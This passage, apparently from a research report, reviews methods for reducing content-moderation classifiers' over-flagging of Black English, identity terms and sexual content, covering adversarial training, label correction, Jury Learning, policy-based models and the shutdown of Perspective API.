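Listing everything that distinguishes a dialect is harder than listing identity terms. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* describes training a classifier against a second model, called an adversary, which predicts whether a tweet is in Black English from the classifier's internal representation of it. The two models train in turns. The adversary learns to predict the dialect more accurately, while the classifier learns to predict the abuse labels using a representation that makes the dialect harder to detect.

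On the dataset of 100,000 tweets that Sap and colleagues also used, the share of harmless Black English tweets marked abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. Overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point, to 80.3%. The researchers don't report how much abuse each version missed or the false positive rate for other tweets, so it is unclear how the gap between dialects changed.

On the smaller dataset of 25,000 tweets, the repair raised the share of harmless Black English tweets marked offensive from 38.3% to 42.6%. The researchers think the test set may be to blame, because annotators had labelled 97% of its Black English tweets toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones. But the repair didn't help on a separate set of 20,000 Black English tweets either, where the rate rose from 23.7% to 24.3%. The training labels may be a better explanation, because if nearly every Black English tweet is labelled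 toxic, a model can't ignore the dialect without also losing much of what it has learned about abuse.

Zhou and colleagues compared several repairs on the larger dataset, leaving out spam. In one, they trained the main model alongside a simple model whose only input was the estimated dialect. The simple model accounted for whatever dialect could predict, so training put less pressure on the main model to learn the same pattern. They then discarded the simple model. In another repair, they kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a model, on the theory that models learn shortcuts from easy examples.

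The researchers also tried their own method, which automatically relabels a toxic tweet as harmless if a classifier finds its standard English rewrite harmless. This changed 954 labels, about 12% of the toxic labels on Black English tweets.

| Training data or method | Harmless Black English tweets flagged | Black users' tweets flagged | White users' tweets flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
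| Trained alongside a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns come from a sample of 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race. Training alongside the dialect-only model changed very little. Keeping the hardest tweets reduced flags for both groups, but proportionally more for white users, so the ratio between the groups rose from 1.74 to 1.84. Correcting the labels lowered the ratio to 1.53, but about two thirds of the original percentage-point gap remained.

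Label correction worked best, but the experiment didn't test how much of the improvement came from choosing the right tweets. The procedure only changed Black English tweets from toxic to harmless, so we would expect a model trained on the new labels to flag the dialect less, even if some of the changes were wrong. Making 954 such changes at random would have been a useful control. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them. F1 fell from 92.3% to 91.6% when measured against the original annotators' labels, which are an unreliable standard.

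Zhou and colleagues warn against using their automatic relabelling on real platforms, because GPT-3, which produced the rewrites, had probably been trained on few varieties of Black English. They recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect or experts in it to label the data.

They also found that a repair for one kind of word can cause errors with another. When they used the two-model method to reduce the classifier's reliance on swear words, the false positive rate for tweets containing them fell from 65% to 44%. But the rate for tweets with ordinary mentions of minority groups rose from 10% to 14%, and overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%.

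### Choosing whose judgement to predict

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person running a classifier choose whose judgement it should predict, whereas correcting labels assumes that each comment has a correct one. Its model predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts what each customer will like.

The person in charge then specifies a jury, for example twelve people with a certain mix of race, gender and politics. The software draws 100 juries that fit from a pool of real annotators. These annotators don't see the new comment. Instead, the software predicts how each juror would rate it on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4, and averages the ratings within each jury. It counts the comment as toxic if the median of the 100 averages is at least 1.

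The makeup of the jury can decide whether a post is flagged. For example, the model might predict that each Black juror would rate a post in Black English 0.5 and that every other juror would rate it 1.3. If two of the twelve jurors are Black, the average is 1.17 and the system flags the post. If five are Black, the average is 0.97 and the post stays up.

Gordon and colleagues trained their system on 107,620 comments rated by 17,280 people. An ordinary classifier's predictions were off by an average of 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. Their system's errors were smaller and more even, at 0.65 and 0.62. This shows that the system is better at predicting how individual annotators will rate comments, but not that their ratings are right.

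Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from communities on Discord, Reddit and Twitch to choose jurors, and could analyse 16 of the resulting juries. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. The juries changed about 14% of the classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that annotators disagreed about. The researchers don't report how many of these changes cleared a comment and how many flagged one. Six of the moderators expected their juries to find more comments toxic, so the experiment isn't evidence that juries reduce over-flagging.

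On a real platform, the company would pick the jury unless it chose to involve its users. Gordon and colleagues want companies to publish the jury's composition so that people can object to it. They warn that a company could exclude a relevant group, or use the jury to avoid responsibility for its decisions. The method also requires private information about annotators. A company can't give seats to gay jurors unless some annotators have disclosed that they are gay, and a data leak could expose them.

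### Changing the threshold, the reviewer or the written policy

A platform can also leave the classifier unchanged and set a higher threshold for flagging posts that contain identity terms, which would take less work than retraining. This might have much the same effect as logit pairing, which also led to fewer false alarms and more missed abuse in comments with these terms. Comparing the two methods at the same false positive rate would show whether Garg and colleagues' model had become better at recognising abuse or only more lenient.

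Simulated juries could help platforms reserve human review for disputed comments. If 95 of 100 juries called a comment toxic, the platform might remove it automatically, and if 55 did, it could send the comment to a moderator. This approach would fail for slang that hardly any of the annotators understood, because the simulated jurors would agree on the wrong label.

A platform can also switch to a model that applies a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released for free in October 2025. A sexual health charity could instruct it to allow explicit anatomical terms but flag offers of paid sex, then revise the instruction the next day. The model gives its reasoning with each decision, which can help a moderator find a badly worded clause, though that reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

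Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. These scores may understate how accurately the models apply each policy. If an answer counts as correct only when the model applies every policy correctly, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score about 47% (0.86⁵). Neither score separates false alarms from missed violations, or one group of users from another.

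Chance and Chang compared communities in their 2026 test of reclaimed slurs. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. A written policy makes a rule easier to change, but the model still has to recognise which posts the rule covers.

### The closure of Perspective

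Jigsaw is closing Perspective API at the end of 2026, so many websites will have to replace their classifier. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced, there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and it wants to work on new problems. It stopped accepting requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective's users lose a free service that covered 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Some may also get more false alarms from its replacement. In the 2024 test of five commercial services, Perspective flagged the smallest share of harmless texts from Civil Comments, but it probably had an advantage because raters had labelled that dataset using Perspective's guidelines.

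Researchers lose the ability to check earlier results. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Their results were already difficult to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without always announcing it. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. Researchers who found fewer false positives in a later study might therefore have been measuring a change in Perspective rather than a difference between the texts.

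Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Other researchers can use these scores to recalculate false positive rates, but not to run a new template test, because the archive may not include the test's sentences. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines, which would let researchers run such tests and investigate why the errors arose.

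The obvious replacements have some of the same problems. Detoxify is free and anyone can keep a copy, but it was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the service's name. *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for users of the forum software Discourse, recommends using a general language model. A forum owner who follows this advice would have to test the model and its instructions together on harmless posts about gay people or in Black English, since changing the model or the instructions could change the errors.

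### Repairs for sexual content

Garg, Kennedy, Zhou, Gordon and their colleagues, along with the researchers who used an adversary, worked on toxicity or hate speech. None of them measured whether a repair reduced over-flagging of sex education, breastfeeding photographs or nude art.

The tests involving sexual content mostly concern changes made when a system is used, such as rewriting prompts for image generators, giving models Bluesky's full policy, and Meta's improved detection of breast cancer text. The Bluesky result combined sexual content with every other kind of harm, and Meta hasn't published false positive rates from before and after its change. gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, so it can't help with photographs.

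Logit pairing could be adapted to images. A developer could collect pairs of photographs of a man and a woman in the same clothes and pose, then penalise the classifier for any difference in score. This would directly address the bias in image classifiers that flagged women for eating or playing sports, because no written policy treats a clothed woman doing these things differently from a clothed man.

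The same penalty would conflict with the labels on pictures of bare chests. Meta's policy bans the woman's picture and allows the man's, so a classifier that gave them equal scores would get one wrong. Before using the penalty, the developer would have to decide whether the policy should treat the two pictures the same.
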